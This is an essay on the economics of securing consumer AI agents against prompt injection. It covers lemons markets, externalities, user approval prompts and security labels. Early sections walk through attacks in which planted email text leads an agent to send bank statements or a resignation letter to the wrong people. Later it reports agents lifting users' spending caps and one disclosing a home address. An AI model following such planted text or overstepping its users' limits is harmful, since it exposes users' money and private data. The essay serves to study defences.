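# Will market pressure alone make consumer AI agents secure?

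## Why a seller of AI agents might spend too little on security

A consumer AI agent is an AI product that individuals buy, or get free, and that has access to their accounts and acts for them, for example by browsing, shopping, answering mail and filling in forms. An agent vendor is a company that offers such a product to the public. Definitions of "agent" vary. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines an agent as any system that uses outside tools to pursue a goal for its user. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) defines it as any assembly of language models, usually with memory and tools, that works towards goals. The second definition emphasizes the connections between the parts, and an attacker can target any of those connections.

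OpenAI's Dots are a current example. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes household chores, such as catching a rise in the internet bill and looking for a better deal, or noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and starting a refund request once the user approves. In December 2026, OpenAI extended Dots to its Plus subscription, which costs $20 a month, according to Bonifacic's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026). Meta has a rival called Muse.

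An AI agent needs access to its user's email, shopping accounts and perhaps bank account to do chores for them. An attacker who misleads the agent can use that access too. Vendors can make such attacks harder, but doing so costs money and often makes the product more annoying to use. Since about 2000, researchers in the economics of information security have found reasons why customer demand tends not to make other software secure enough. Most of those reasons seem to apply to agents, though customers may still avoid insecure agents and push vendors to improve them.

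### From planted text to loss

Prompt injection is text planted in something an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if its user had written it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares it to phishing, except that the target of the deception is an AI instead of a person. Agents are vulnerable because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Developers train models to prioritize the user's instructions, and they build detectors for suspicious passages. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, describes such measures as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to "a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two". It suggests thinking of the model as a confusable deputy, a helper that someone with less authority can persuade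 to use its authority for them.

OpenAI itself uses the example of a user who asks an agent to answer the mail that came in overnight. One message comes from an attacker and contains a passage meant for the agent. The agent has to read every message to do the job, and it mistakes the passage for part of its task. It searches the mailbox for bank statements, which it can open because the user gave it access to the mailbox, and sends them to the attacker. The user comes back to a tidy inbox. The loss comes later, perhaps when the attacker uses the account details to impersonate the user at the bank, or writes to the user's relatives with a plausible story about an urgent payment. The agent had permission to do everything it did, and nobody guessed a password or broke into a computer.

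The attack needs an agent that can see private data, read material from strangers, and send something out. The Frontier Model Forum reports that practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta", and gives the obvious remedy of never letting one agent have all three capabilities. An agent that may write only to approved recipients can't email bank statements to a stranger, but it is also much worse at answering email. Much of what a seller gives up to secure an agent is usefulness of this kind, which never appears in a security budget.

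OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an AI attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses in the agent inside its Atlas browser. The attacker wrote an email that led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI used the finding to strengthen the agent, but wrote in the same post that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". If that is right, no vendor can make its agent completely secure, and each has to decide how many successful attacks to tolerate.

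It is unclear how common prompt injection attacks are today. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers". Google's scans of the web found that malicious planted instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, though neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. The increase does not show how many people lost anything. Agents do have weaknesses to exploit. In Cornell Tech and Yale tests reported in PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), nine of ten leading models lifted spending caps that users had set.

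When an attack succeeds, the user may lose money, privacy or time spent sorting out the problem. The vendor loses if the user finds out what happened and cancels, or if somebody makes the vendor pay. A bank may end up refunding a payment that an agent made, and may not know that an agent was involved. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that large American banks had been detecting agents inside customers' accounts, and that in many cases the customer had handed over a username or password, against the bank's terms. A month earlier, a group of global banks had warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

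An insecure agent can also harm third parties, and that harm won't appear in the vendor's accounts. The agent can expose emails from the user's friends, who didn't choose it or see its settings, and a shop can lose goods it ships on a fraudulent order.

### Used cars and antivirus software

Economists call it asymmetric information when a seller knows more than the buyer about a product's quality. George Akerlof won a Nobel prize for showing how much damage this can do. In their 2008 survey, *Information Security Economics*, Anderson and Moore illustrate the problem with a town that has 100 used cars for sale. Fifty are in good order and worth $2,000 each, and fifty are "lemons" worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which.

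A buyer who can't tell good cars from lemons might offer the average, $1,500. No owner of a good car will sell for that, so only lemons are on offer. Buyers can work this out too, and the price settles close to $1,000. Even without fraud, the good cars stay off the market, although plenty of people would have paid $2,000 for one if they could have identified it.

Anderson and Moore apply the argument to antivirus software. People who can't tell a good product from a bad one might as well buy the $10 package as the $20 one, so the maker of the better package gets nothing for the extra work. The same applies to agents. Suppose one vendor spends a dollar per subscriber per month on resisting prompt injection and its rival spends nothing. Both agents cost $20 and book the same flight in the demonstration video, so buyers can't tell which is more secure. The careful vendor then earns a dollar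 less per customer each month than its rival.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies Akerlof's argument to a related case, in which AI agents hire one another. In its example, a planning agent passes part of a contract review to an agent that advertises this skill. The hired agent uses a cheap model that writes fluent legal prose but doesn't reliably keep track of which party indemnifies which. A provider that had invested in getting this right would have posted the same advertisement and earned the same fee. The paper also lists economists' remedies for lemons markets. A good seller can send a signal that would be too expensive for a bad one to copy, such as a long warranty. A buyer can screen sellers by offering terms that only a good one would accept. Or the two can deal with each other often enough for a reputation to form.

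Reputation gives sellers a reason to invest in security only if buyers find out how secure the product is, and they are less likely to discover that an agent is insecure than that a car is faulty. Someone whose agent leaked a bank statement in March and who loses money in June has little reason to connect the two, and may recommend the agent to friends in between. Public statements about risk don't help much either. Anderson (2020) remarks in *Economics*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, that security firms and the police tend to talk up threats, while software vendors, online shops and banks play them down.

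A good objection to this argument is that Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, while agent vendors may not. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a Financial Cryptography blog post written against Anderson's use of the lemons story, argues that sellers of security are as ignorant as their customers, and calls the result a market for silver bullets. Its best evidence concerns the customers. In a survey by the research firm Forrester, nearly every company rated its own security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. The post acknowledges that it has only anecdotes to show that sellers are ignorant. It proposes a test worth running, which would compare suppliers' claims with the incidents their customers suffer to see whether the two are related at all.

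Anderson and Moore partly agree. They write that security can be "even worse than a lemons market" because the vendor doesn't know how secure its software is either, so buyers have no reason to pay more for security and vendors have little reason to invest in it. The objection is somewhat stronger for agents. Nichols and colleagues report that validating an agent is more ambiguous than validating ordinary software, and participants in their workshop complained repeatedly that there was no standard test environment for comparing two agents side by side. OpenAI itself says that the nature of prompt injection makes it hard to give firm guarantees.

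Still, a vendor knows more than its customers about how secure its agent is. OpenAI can run its trained attacker against its own agent thousands of times and read the agent's full reasoning, which it doesn't disclose to outsiders. It knows what it spent and which attacks still got through last week, but it can't know how many attacks it has failed to imagine. So the vendor has a rough and partial idea of its product's quality, and the customer has almost none. That difference is enough for the lemons argument to work, but disclosure alone wouldn't solve the problem, because buyers would still be guessing even if a vendor published everything it knew. Somebody would also have to do new testing.

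### Losses that fall on someone else

Even if buyers could see quality perfectly, they would pay only for the protection that was worth something to them. They would have little reason to pay to prevent an externality, which is a harm that falls on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller. The standard example is a coal fire, which heats one house and sends its smoke over the neighbours. Camp and Wolfram applied the comparison to computers in 2000, because someone who connects an insecure PC to the internet doesn't bear all the harm that results. In the same year, Hal Varian used it to explain why people bought less antivirus protection than seemed sensible. As Anderson and Moore retell it, a rational person might well pay $20 to stop a virus from wrecking her hard disk, but she was less keen to pay $20 to stop one from using her machine to attack Amazon's or Microsoft's website, which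 is what viruses mostly did at the time.

A hijacked agent can harm both its user and other people. A well-informed user would pay to stop it from emptying their own account, but even that user might pay little to stop it from handing over other people's letters or sending convincing scams to everyone in the address book. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. The harm from the leaked bank statement is at least delayed and hard to trace. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) likewise treats the costs that one firm's AI agents impose on other firms as an externality, though the agents it describes cause harm by pursuing their own aims, without an attacker.

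Externalities can also be positive. Anderson and Moore cite a 1997 study by Ayres and Levitt of Lojack, a hidden device that helps to recover stolen cars. It found that once enough owners in a city had installed Lojack, car theft there plummeted because dealing in stolen cars had become too dangerous. This benefited owners without the device as much as owners with it. Similarly, if most agents became hard to hijack, planting text to hijack them might stop being worth a criminal's time, and users of every brand would gain. But a vendor setting its own security budget has no reason to count the benefit to its competitors' customers.

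Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. An example from banking helped to start the field of security economics. In the United States, banks had to refund a customer who disputed a card transaction unless they could show that she was trying to cheat them. British banks generally avoided refunds by saying that their systems were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security than American ones and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore suggest this may have been because staff who knew that complaints would not be taken seriously became lazy and careless.

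An agent vendor is in something like the British position to the extent that the user bears the loss. Users bear it on the accounts for AI agents that the broker Robinhood now offers, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Vendors also leave some of the precautions to users. OpenAI advises users to read each confirmation request carefully, to watch the agent while it is on a banking site, and to avoid broad instructions. This is decent advice, but following it means doing a fair part of the job the agent was meant to do. The Frontier Model Forum also worries that people who click through such requests create only an "illusion of oversight".

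Users can also be careless at others' expense. Anderson notes that Volvos are known for protecting their occupants, but that Volvo drivers have more accidents. Bad drivers may choose Volvos, or people may drive faster when they feel safe. If the feeling of safety is the cause, users who read about an agent's new safeguard will connect the bank account they had kept back, which will offset part of what the vendor gains from the safeguard.

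### The reward for shipping first

Vendors also have a reason to hurry. Anderson and Moore describe "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" as perfectly rational in many software markets. Software is expensive to develop, but each further copy costs almost nothing. Users go where other users and compatible products already are, and then find it expensive to switch. Such markets tend to end up with one or two dominant firms, so releasing a product early matters more than making it good. A company competing for dominance also has to please the businesses whose products make its own useful, and security mostly gets in their way.

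Anderson, following Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, values a software company at the total cost its customers would face if they switched. A firm with 100 staff that has paid $150 each for Microsoft Office could save $15,000 by moving to a free program, but it will move only if retraining people and converting files costs less than that. Switching costs seem likely to be high for agents. OpenAI says that Dots "learn what matters to you", and an owner who switched would have to teach a competitor's product everything their dot had learnt. A customer signed up this winter may therefore be worth several years of subscriptions, and one lost to a faster rival may not come back.

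According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. In *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026), the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz told CBS News that leading firms had rushed personal agents to market without sufficient security. This is one expert's judgement, and we can't tell from it what the vendors would have done with another six months, but it is consistent with the pressure to release early.

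### The vendor's sum

All these arguments bear on a single comparison. Take a safeguard that costs C a year, counting engineers, computing power, delay, and the customers who leave because the agent keeps asking them things. A vendor that cares only about profit will add it if

incidents avoided × (revenue lost + compensation + fines, per incident) > C.

Society as a whole wants the safeguard if

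incidents avoided × total harm per incident > C.

The left-hand sides differ only in the term after the multiplication sign. Total harm includes harm to the user, the bank, the correspondents and everyone else, while the vendor's bracket includes only the losses that the vendor itself bears. Compensation and fines transfer money, so they don't undo any of the harm, but they can bring the amount in the vendor's bracket closer to the total harm.

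A hypothetical example shows how much the two can differ. An agent has 10 million users, and 1 in 1,000 of them suffers a successful prompt injection each year, for a total of 10,000 incidents. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year would cut the rate to 1 in 5,000, or 2,000 incidents, preventing 8,000. Each incident does $1,000 of harm in total.

| What counts | Per incident | For 8,000 incidents | Against a cost of $2 million |
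|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | $1,000 | $8 million | Worth doing |
| Vendor's lost revenue | $50 | $0.4 million | Vendor does nothing |
| Lost revenue plus $300 compensation | $350 | $2.8 million | Vendor acts |

The safeguard costs $2 million and brings society $8 million in benefits, a net gain of $6 million. If the vendor loses only $50 of revenue per incident, the safeguard saves it just $400,000, so it doesn't adopt it. This can happen without anyone at the company being malicious or careless. If the vendor must also pay $300 in compensation per incident, the safeguard saves it $2.8 million, and it goes ahead.

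The vendor has a financial reason to act if lost custom, compensation and fines together cost it more than $250 per incident, which is the $2 million divided by 8,000. If both the $50 and the $300 depend on somebody tracing the incident to the agent, and this happens in fewer than five cases out of seven, the expected loss drops below $250 and the vendor no longer has that reason. A leaked bank statement makes this more likely because the harm it causes is slow to appear and hard to trace.

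Safeguards also come in degrees. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a firm's cost per unit of output as a + b/n^β, where n is the amount of data used in safety training, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for falling short of that, and β is how quickly more data reduces the penalty. Gordon and Loeb proposed the same form in 2002 for the risk of security breaches. In this form, each additional dollar spent on safeguards brings a smaller benefit than the one before. A vendor keeps spending until the next dollar would save it less than a dollar, and that point usually comes before the spending stops being worthwhile for society.

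In the invented example, suppose that spending another $500,000 would halve the remaining 2,000 incidents and prevent $1 million of harm. At $350 an incident, the vendor would save only $350,000, so it declines. Market pressure can therefore produce a visible improvement and still leave out security spending that would prevent more harm than it costs.

When a vendor weighs the cost of a safeguard against the losses it would prevent, the least certain number is how many incidents the safeguard will avoid. A vendor can't know this if it doesn't know how secure its agent is, and the answer also depends on attackers who may not have appeared yet. In late 2025, when criminals were barely interested according to OpenAI, a vendor could have argued on strictly financial grounds for waiting to add the safeguard.

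### Reasons to expect the market to work

OpenAI was training an AI attacker against its own browser agent within weeks of writing that real attackers had hardly taken up the technique. It must have expected weak security to lose it some customers, or else had a motive other than profit. The case for trusting the market starts from facts like this one, and it is stronger than the lemons argument suggests.

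An agent vendor with subscribers needs them to keep renewing, whereas a used-car dealer may never see the buyer again. The prisoners' dilemma shows why this matters. Each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, so if they play only once, both cheat. If they expect to meet again, cooperation can be worthwhile. Anderson recalls Robert Axelrod's tournaments between computer programs, in which one of the best strategies was tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. A subscriber can play tit-for-tat by staying while the agent behaves well and leaving when it doesn't. The best-known vendors also sell many products under one name, so a scandal over an agent could drive away customers who never used it.

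Competition may also encourage spending on safety. Tsoy models a market in which one company supplies an AI model and several rival firms build on it. Accidents cost the firms money through damaged reputations or penalties. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so the firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profits. But the supplier of the underlying model may invest too little, because its fees return only part of the benefit. OpenAI makes both the model and the agent, so it doesn't fit either role neatly.

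This argument counts against the idea that competition always erodes safety, but it has limits. Tsoy applies it only to lower-impact errors, and the model includes an accident only as a cost to the firm. It leaves out harm that the firm doesn't bear, such as the harm to the friends whose letters leaked. Even if firms spend more on safety than the industry's joint profits would call for, they may still spend less than the harm would justify.

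A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year. If every victim in the invented example noticed the attack, blamed the agent and left for a year, the vendor would lose 8,000 × $240, or $1.92 million, slightly less than the $2 million safeguard costs. Whether the market disciplines agent vendors therefore depends heavily on how customers who haven't been attacked respond. If one notorious failure led half a percent of all users, 50,000 people, to cancel for a year, the vendor would lose $12 million. The safeguard would then be worth buying, even at the original $50 per ordinary incident, if it also made such a failure 14 percentage points less likely in a given year.

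Some agents have no subscription to cancel. Muse is free, and Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). This commission gives Meta a reason to keep users' trust, since a user who stops trusting Muse stops buying through it. But it also rewards Meta for interrupting purchases as little as possible, and interruptions are one of the main safeguards available.

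### Telling a cause from a coincidence

Arguments of this kind can show the direction of a pressure, but judging its strength takes evidence. That evidence comes mostly from older products, whose security often did improve after customers complained or a law came into force. The timing alone doesn't show that the complaints or the law caused the improvement, but three tests help determine whether they did.

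Timing is the easiest evidence to check. If pressure caused an improvement, the improvement should follow it after about as long as the work would take. An improvement that began earlier needs another explanation, unless firms saw the pressure coming, as they usually do with laws. But timing alone is weak evidence of a cause. Ozment and Schechter found that, over six years, researchers disclosed new flaws in the unchanged core of an operating system at a falling rate. Anderson and Moore cite this as a sign that disclosing flaws improves security in the long run. They may be right, but the rate would also fall if the people looking for flaws had lost interest and moved on to newer code.

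Comparing against similar firms or products that the pressure didn't reach solves part of this problem. The story of the American and British banks includes such a comparison, but the two countries' banking systems differ in many ways besides who pays for disputed transactions. Lojack allows a better comparison, because it can be studied across many cities where car owners adopted it at different rates.

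The remaining test is whether the thing targeted changed more than other things did. If Lojack reduced car theft, car theft should have fallen further than burglary, which a device in a car does nothing to prevent. If both fell by similar amounts, better policing or a better economy would be the more likely cause. Anderson and Moore's other example of disclosure looks stronger by this standard. Arora and colleagues found that vendors fixed flaws faster once the flaws were public, and repair speed is what publicity should affect. Attacks also rose at first, so a pressure can pass this test and still do some harm.

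The comparison group and the targeting test matter more than usual for agents, because vendors keep retraining their models to resist new attacks and the number of attackers changes for unrelated reasons. Suppose a country requires vendors to get the user's confirmation before any payment, and hijacked payments then fall by half. If they fell less in countries without the rule, and if leaks of private mail, which the rule doesn't cover, stayed level, the rule very probably caused the drop. If the leaks also halved, the vendors had most likely just released a better model.

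## Whether buyers can judge security and will pay for it

Even customers who care about security will reward a vendor for a secure agent only if they notice that it is more secure than its rivals, understand what the difference means for them, and will accept a higher price or less convenience to get it. Android phones provide good evidence on whether customers notice and understand such differences. The evidence on whether they will accept a higher price or less convenience comes mostly from experiments with smart household devices.

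### What Android's permission screens told users

A permission lets an app, a browser extension or an agent use a protected resource, such as location, contacts or the contents of a page. In 2011, Google did not review Android apps and relied on users to judge them. Before installing an app, users saw a final page listing the permissions it requested, and they could accept them all or cancel. The list was free and appeared just before users committed to the app, so this page is a fair test of whether informing people is enough.

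*Android Permissions* (2012), by Felt, Ha and colleagues, reports two studies designed to check each other. In September 2011 the researchers surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps. The next month they met 25 people in a coffee shop and watched them install a shopping-coupon app on their own phones. These participants thought the interview was about how people choose apps, and learned only at the end that the researchers worked on security.

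In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. In the coffee shop, 4 of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess looked at them. Ten others knew that the page listed permissions but didn't look, and ten didn't know that it did. Three of those who knew said they used to read the list but had stopped. About 90% of apps triggered a warning, so a warning gave users little reason to think that a particular app was dangerous.

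Comprehension was worse, with 8 of 302 people in the survey correctly answering all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. The marking was strict, because an answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. About half of the answers included at least one correct option. Some of the errors came from how Android presented the permissions. It listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of people thought this permission let an app charge purchases to their credit card, almost as many as the 35% who knew it let an app place calls.

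The coffee-shop participants also looked at the permissions of an app they already used, and said whether it could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of 25 were right, which is no better than guessing. The question is hard because Android had 134 permissions at the time. To rule out texting, a user has to know that there is a separate permission for it and then notice that this permission is missing from the app's list.

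People also overstated how much permission screens affected them. In the survey, 57% claimed to have rejected an app because of its permissions, but only 20% of the people interviewed could describe a case in detail. Only two of the 25 interviewees paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and acted on them. Felt and colleagues suggest that a small expert minority might protect everyone else by complaining in app reviews, which most participants read.

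Android's designers had put the list of permissions at installation because they feared that people who saw too many prompts would start clicking "OK" on all of them. Android 6, released in 2015, nevertheless moved to prompts during use, so that an app asks for location when it first needs it. According to *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (Tahaei, Abu-Salma and Rashid, 2023), research shows that people tend to grant a request when it matches their expectations and seems necessary for the app to work. This is a sensible rule, and prompts during use make it easier to apply. It works well against a torch app that asks for the user's contacts, but it doesn't help against a dishonest map app, which has as good a reason to ask for location as an honest one.

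In August 2022, Tahaei and colleagues surveyed 309 Android and iPhone users in Britain and found that 57.9% had never withdrawn an app permission. They saw no reason to, didn't know how, or hadn't thought of it. Almost a third saw no harm in granting permissions. Apps have kept asking for permissions they don't need, although Google's warnings to developers have reduced the number.

Even users who understood every permission would know only what an app was allowed to do, not how easily an outsider could take it over. Two agents with the same access to a mailbox would have identical permission screens, even if one were far easier to hijack.

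### What people say they would pay

Buyers also have trouble judging the security of Internet of Things (IoT) devices, which are everyday products that connect to the internet, such as cameras, thermostats and speakers. Emami-Naeini and three co-authors interviewed owners for a 2019 paper, and those who had looked for security and privacy information before buying said it was difficult or impossible to find.

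Owning a device doesn't help people much in judging its security. In *Am I Just Dumb?*, Van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people in the Netherlands to try following government advice to install updates and change default passwords on bestselling devices. Participants established whether the device was up to date in fewer than half of their 84 attempts to check for updates. In 50 of the 84 password attempts, they found the password for an online account instead of one on the device, and in 49 of those they believed they had followed the advice. The researchers found no default password of the kind described in the advice on any of the six devices. No participant realised this, even though the researchers had warned them that some settings might not apply.

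To find out what buyers would pay for security, researchers have to give them information that shops don't. Blythe, Johnson and Manning (2020), in *What is security worth to consumers?*, told each of 971 people in Britain the typical price of one device. They then asked how much more the person would pay for a version with 50% or 90% fewer security incidents a year, such as viruses or lost personal data.

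| Device | Typical price | Average extra payment | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi router | £40 | £25.20 | 63% |
| Security camera | £160 | £63.86 | 40% |
| Smart watch | £230 | £73.03 | 32% |
| Thermostat | £180 | £50.29 | 28% |
| Smart TV | £500 | £68.82 | 14% |

There is good reason to doubt these large sums. People offered a 90% cut in incidents didn't offer significantly more than people offered a 50% cut. The first product would leave a fifth as many incidents as the second, so someone buying protection should usually value it more. Blythe and colleagues suggest that their sample may have been too small to detect the difference, or that people couldn't value a percentage cut without knowing how likely an incident was to begin with. Many participants may instead have been expressing approval of security and picked a sum that sounded respectable. The answers also varied with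 what people had done beforehand. Those who had just ranked security features for a possible label offered £78 extra for a safer camera, compared with £53 from those who hadn't.

People answering a survey can say they would pay more for security without having to pay it. Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), which tested 180 Americans interested in buying a smart speaker or smoke detector priced at $60. Each participant was given a list and chose between two discount coupons in every row. For example, one coupon always gave $35 off a speaker that received no security updates, while the other was for a speaker with automatic updates, and its discount fell from $35 to $10 in $5 steps. Someone who still preferred the safer speaker at $20 off, but not at $15 off, valued the updates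 at between $15 and $20. Participants were told they would receive the coupon they had chosen in one randomly picked row, so anyone who exaggerated risked getting the coupon they wanted less.

In the second phase, 50 people compared whole labels. They would pay $38.36 more for a speaker with the most protective label than for one with the least protective label, and $33.63 more than for one whose label disclosed nothing. This is better evidence than a bare survey question, but the money was a discount participants expected to receive, and nobody bought anything. The researchers later told participants that the new model didn't exist and paid everyone $10.

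The amounts aren't fully consistent either. Participants valued the speaker with no information at $22.83 more than the one with the bad label. Adding the $33.63 premium for the best label over no information gives a gap of about $56 between the best and worst labels, well above the $38.36 they reported. The list stopped at $45, which may explain part of the discrepancy. It would still be wrong to treat any of these figures as a market price.

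The experiment also screened out people who would have failed at the earlier steps, because its second phase counted only participants who could define every item on the labels. In the first phase, 60% of those asked what "no access control" meant got it wrong. Almost all of them thought it meant that the manufacturer had no control over the device, when it meant that the owner couldn't control who used it. A shopper who made that mistake might pay extra for the less secure product.

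Participants were also less willing to accept inconvenience than to pay. They rated multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, as safer than a password, but they wouldn't pay more for it, mainly because it is inconvenient. Many safeguards for agents, such as extra confirmations, are similarly inconvenient.

Fewer people choose protection when the alternative is cash. Ul Haque and Khan (2025), in *Investigating Users' Decision-making for Data Privacy Controls*, offered 265 Americans entry to a lottery for a smart camera or light bulb. Entrants chose whether the device would come with a year of premium privacy controls, or with basic controls and between $9.99 and $29.99 in cash. Two thirds chose the cash, 26% chose the premium controls, and the rest declined to enter. People chose the premium controls more often when the risk was greater, at 36% for the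 camera and 16% for the bulb. The study tested privacy settings, so it is only indirect evidence of whether buyers will pay for resistance to attack.

A monthly subscription is closer to the way people buy agents. Blythe and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Rowe and Wood, in which American internet users said they would pay about $7.24 a month for better security from their internet provider. Even if they overstated that amount a hundredfold, they would still pay about 87 cents a year, while the safeguard in the earlier invented example cost 20 cents per user per year. For cheap safeguards that work out of sight, price is probably a smaller obstacle for vendors than customers' inability to see which agents have them.

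### What labels have changed so far

A security label could make the difference visible. Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, concluded from another survey that people would pay more for labelled devices. But the results from Emami-Naeini and colleagues suggest that, if labels are voluntary, the maker of an insecure speaker does better by disclosing nothing. Of their 50 participants, 15 said they would assume that an unlabelled speaker was much like others on the market. If shoppers instead assumed the worst about any product without a label, every maker except the worst would want one. The researchers recommend making labels mandatory.

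Singapore has run a labelling scheme since 2020. Its four levels range from basic requirements, such as no shared default passwords, to laboratory attempts to break into the device. The scheme is voluntary for most products, but Wi-Fi routers have to meet the lowest level, so the number of labelled routers is weak evidence of what buyers want. A better test would compare sales of similar devices with different labels. Blythe and colleagues point out that such studies are difficult because researchers struggle to assess devices' security and to obtain sales data. Labels solve the first problem. Comparing the security of devices in Singapore with that of devices elsewhere would be less informative, because a manufacturer that improves a product for one country may sell the same version everywhere.

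The United States has been slower. The Federal Communications Commission approved rules for a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, in March 2024, but the programme's lead administrator, UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025, before the mark had appeared in shops. Cranor, Agarwal and Emami-Naeini questioned the label's design. In *Internet of Things Security and Privacy Labels Should Empower Consumers*, they studied how 518 people reacted to a minimal label with a trust mark and argued that the packaging should also carry the most relevant security and privacy facts. Britain set legal requirements instead of relying on labels.

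The case for labels rests mostly on experiments in which researchers showed people the label and asked them to consider it. Participants in Felt and colleagues' coffee-shop study also had a list of permissions in front of them, but most didn't read it.

### Approval prompts for agents

Agents have brought back permission prompts during use, but they show many more than phone apps do. An agent may ask before each email, purchase or file change, while an app may ask only once for access to contacts.

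Much of the recent evidence comes from people who write software, who should understand the risks better than most consumers. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read permission requests carefully. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". The study also cites a figure that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. A careful user would also approve most requests if most were harmless, so this figure doesn't prove that users are careless. To measure attention, researchers would have to include some harmful requests and count how many people refused them. But Android users claimed to reject apps far more often than they could show they had, so the share of practitioners who really read the requests may well be below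 47.7%.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases by turning on a "YOLO mode" that removes the prompts, to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains, so a user can read the prompt properly and still not know what it permits. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval prompts succeed.

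Consumers face the same difficulty. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) cites a news report that Meta's Muse gave out a user's home address without permission and sent a buyer to his house. People who let an agent arrange a sale may not realise that they need to decide beforehand what it is allowed to tell the buyer.

Experiments with more ordinary tasks have begun, but their methods may make people look more attentive than they are at home. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) takes participants through a simulated day in which an assistant performs 18 actions, such as sorting their inbox and getting them to the airport. Some are asked to approve each action, some let the assistant decide when to ask, and some set standing rules in advance. All are told to answer carefully. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*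 (2025) asks participants how much they care about privacy before it asks for their decisions. Both methods are reasonable ways to learn what people want an agent to do, but neither reproduces the conditions of a busy afternoon when someone has already answered many prompts.

All of this research covers what happens after the user has an agent. It doesn't show whether anyone picked that agent for its security, so for now the evidence on willingness to pay has to come from cameras and speakers. Hed Kovetz, a security expert interviewed by CBS News, doesn't trust any commercially available agent with his email or bank details. He advises consumers to be careful about what they share. That reduces the harm from an attack, but it doesn't steer customers to the most secure vendor.

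### Could agents have crash tests?

Car buyers can't judge a car's safety by looking at it, but they can look up its crash-test rating. Similarly, an independent laboratory could attack competing agents and publish a score for each. Buyers could then compare agents' security without understanding prompt injection, and vendors would have a reason to compete on it.

Some AI models resist attacks much better than others. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's own tests of prompt injection in a browser, in which the attacker could try repeatedly. The attack succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 1.29% against its successor, Sonnet 4.6. A buyer would surely want to know which model their agent uses. But a company's tests of its own models don't allow a fair comparison with a rival that uses different attacks. Academic benchmarks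 such as AgentDojo and WASP run the same tests on different agents, so they are the closest thing to a public rating, but they are written for researchers rather than for people choosing a $20 subscription.

Crash tests have advantages that a test of agents would lack. Attackers change their methods in response to published results, while the conditions of a crash stay the same. A vendor could also train its agent to resist the published attacks without making it much safer against new ones. The car on sale is essentially the one the laboratory crashed, but the Anthropic figures show how much a single model update can change an agent's security, so an older rating might no longer apply. The laboratory would also have to measure how much useful work each agent does, because an agent that refuses to open any email would get a perfect security score.

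Testers could still rate agents' security by keeping some attacks secret, hiring people to invent new ones, repeating the tests after major updates and giving each score an expiry date. This would cost more than a single car crash test, and the testers would need either funding from someone other than the vendors they rate or firm protection from those vendors' influence.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement in car safety came from ratings, because legal requirements were in force at the same time. The United States required seat belts in new cars from 1968, about a decade before its government began publishing crash-test results.

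Car theft may be a better comparison, because thieves adapt as hackers do. Blythe and colleagues cite Gloria Laycock's 2004 study of Britain's car theft index as an example of successful pressure on manufacturers. The index ranked models by how often they were stolen, so it measured security against real criminals rather than in laboratory tests. A similar index for agents would count successful attacks per million users. But people report stolen cars, whereas many leaks would go unnoticed. A vendor that looked hard for leaks would therefore appear less secure than one that didn't.

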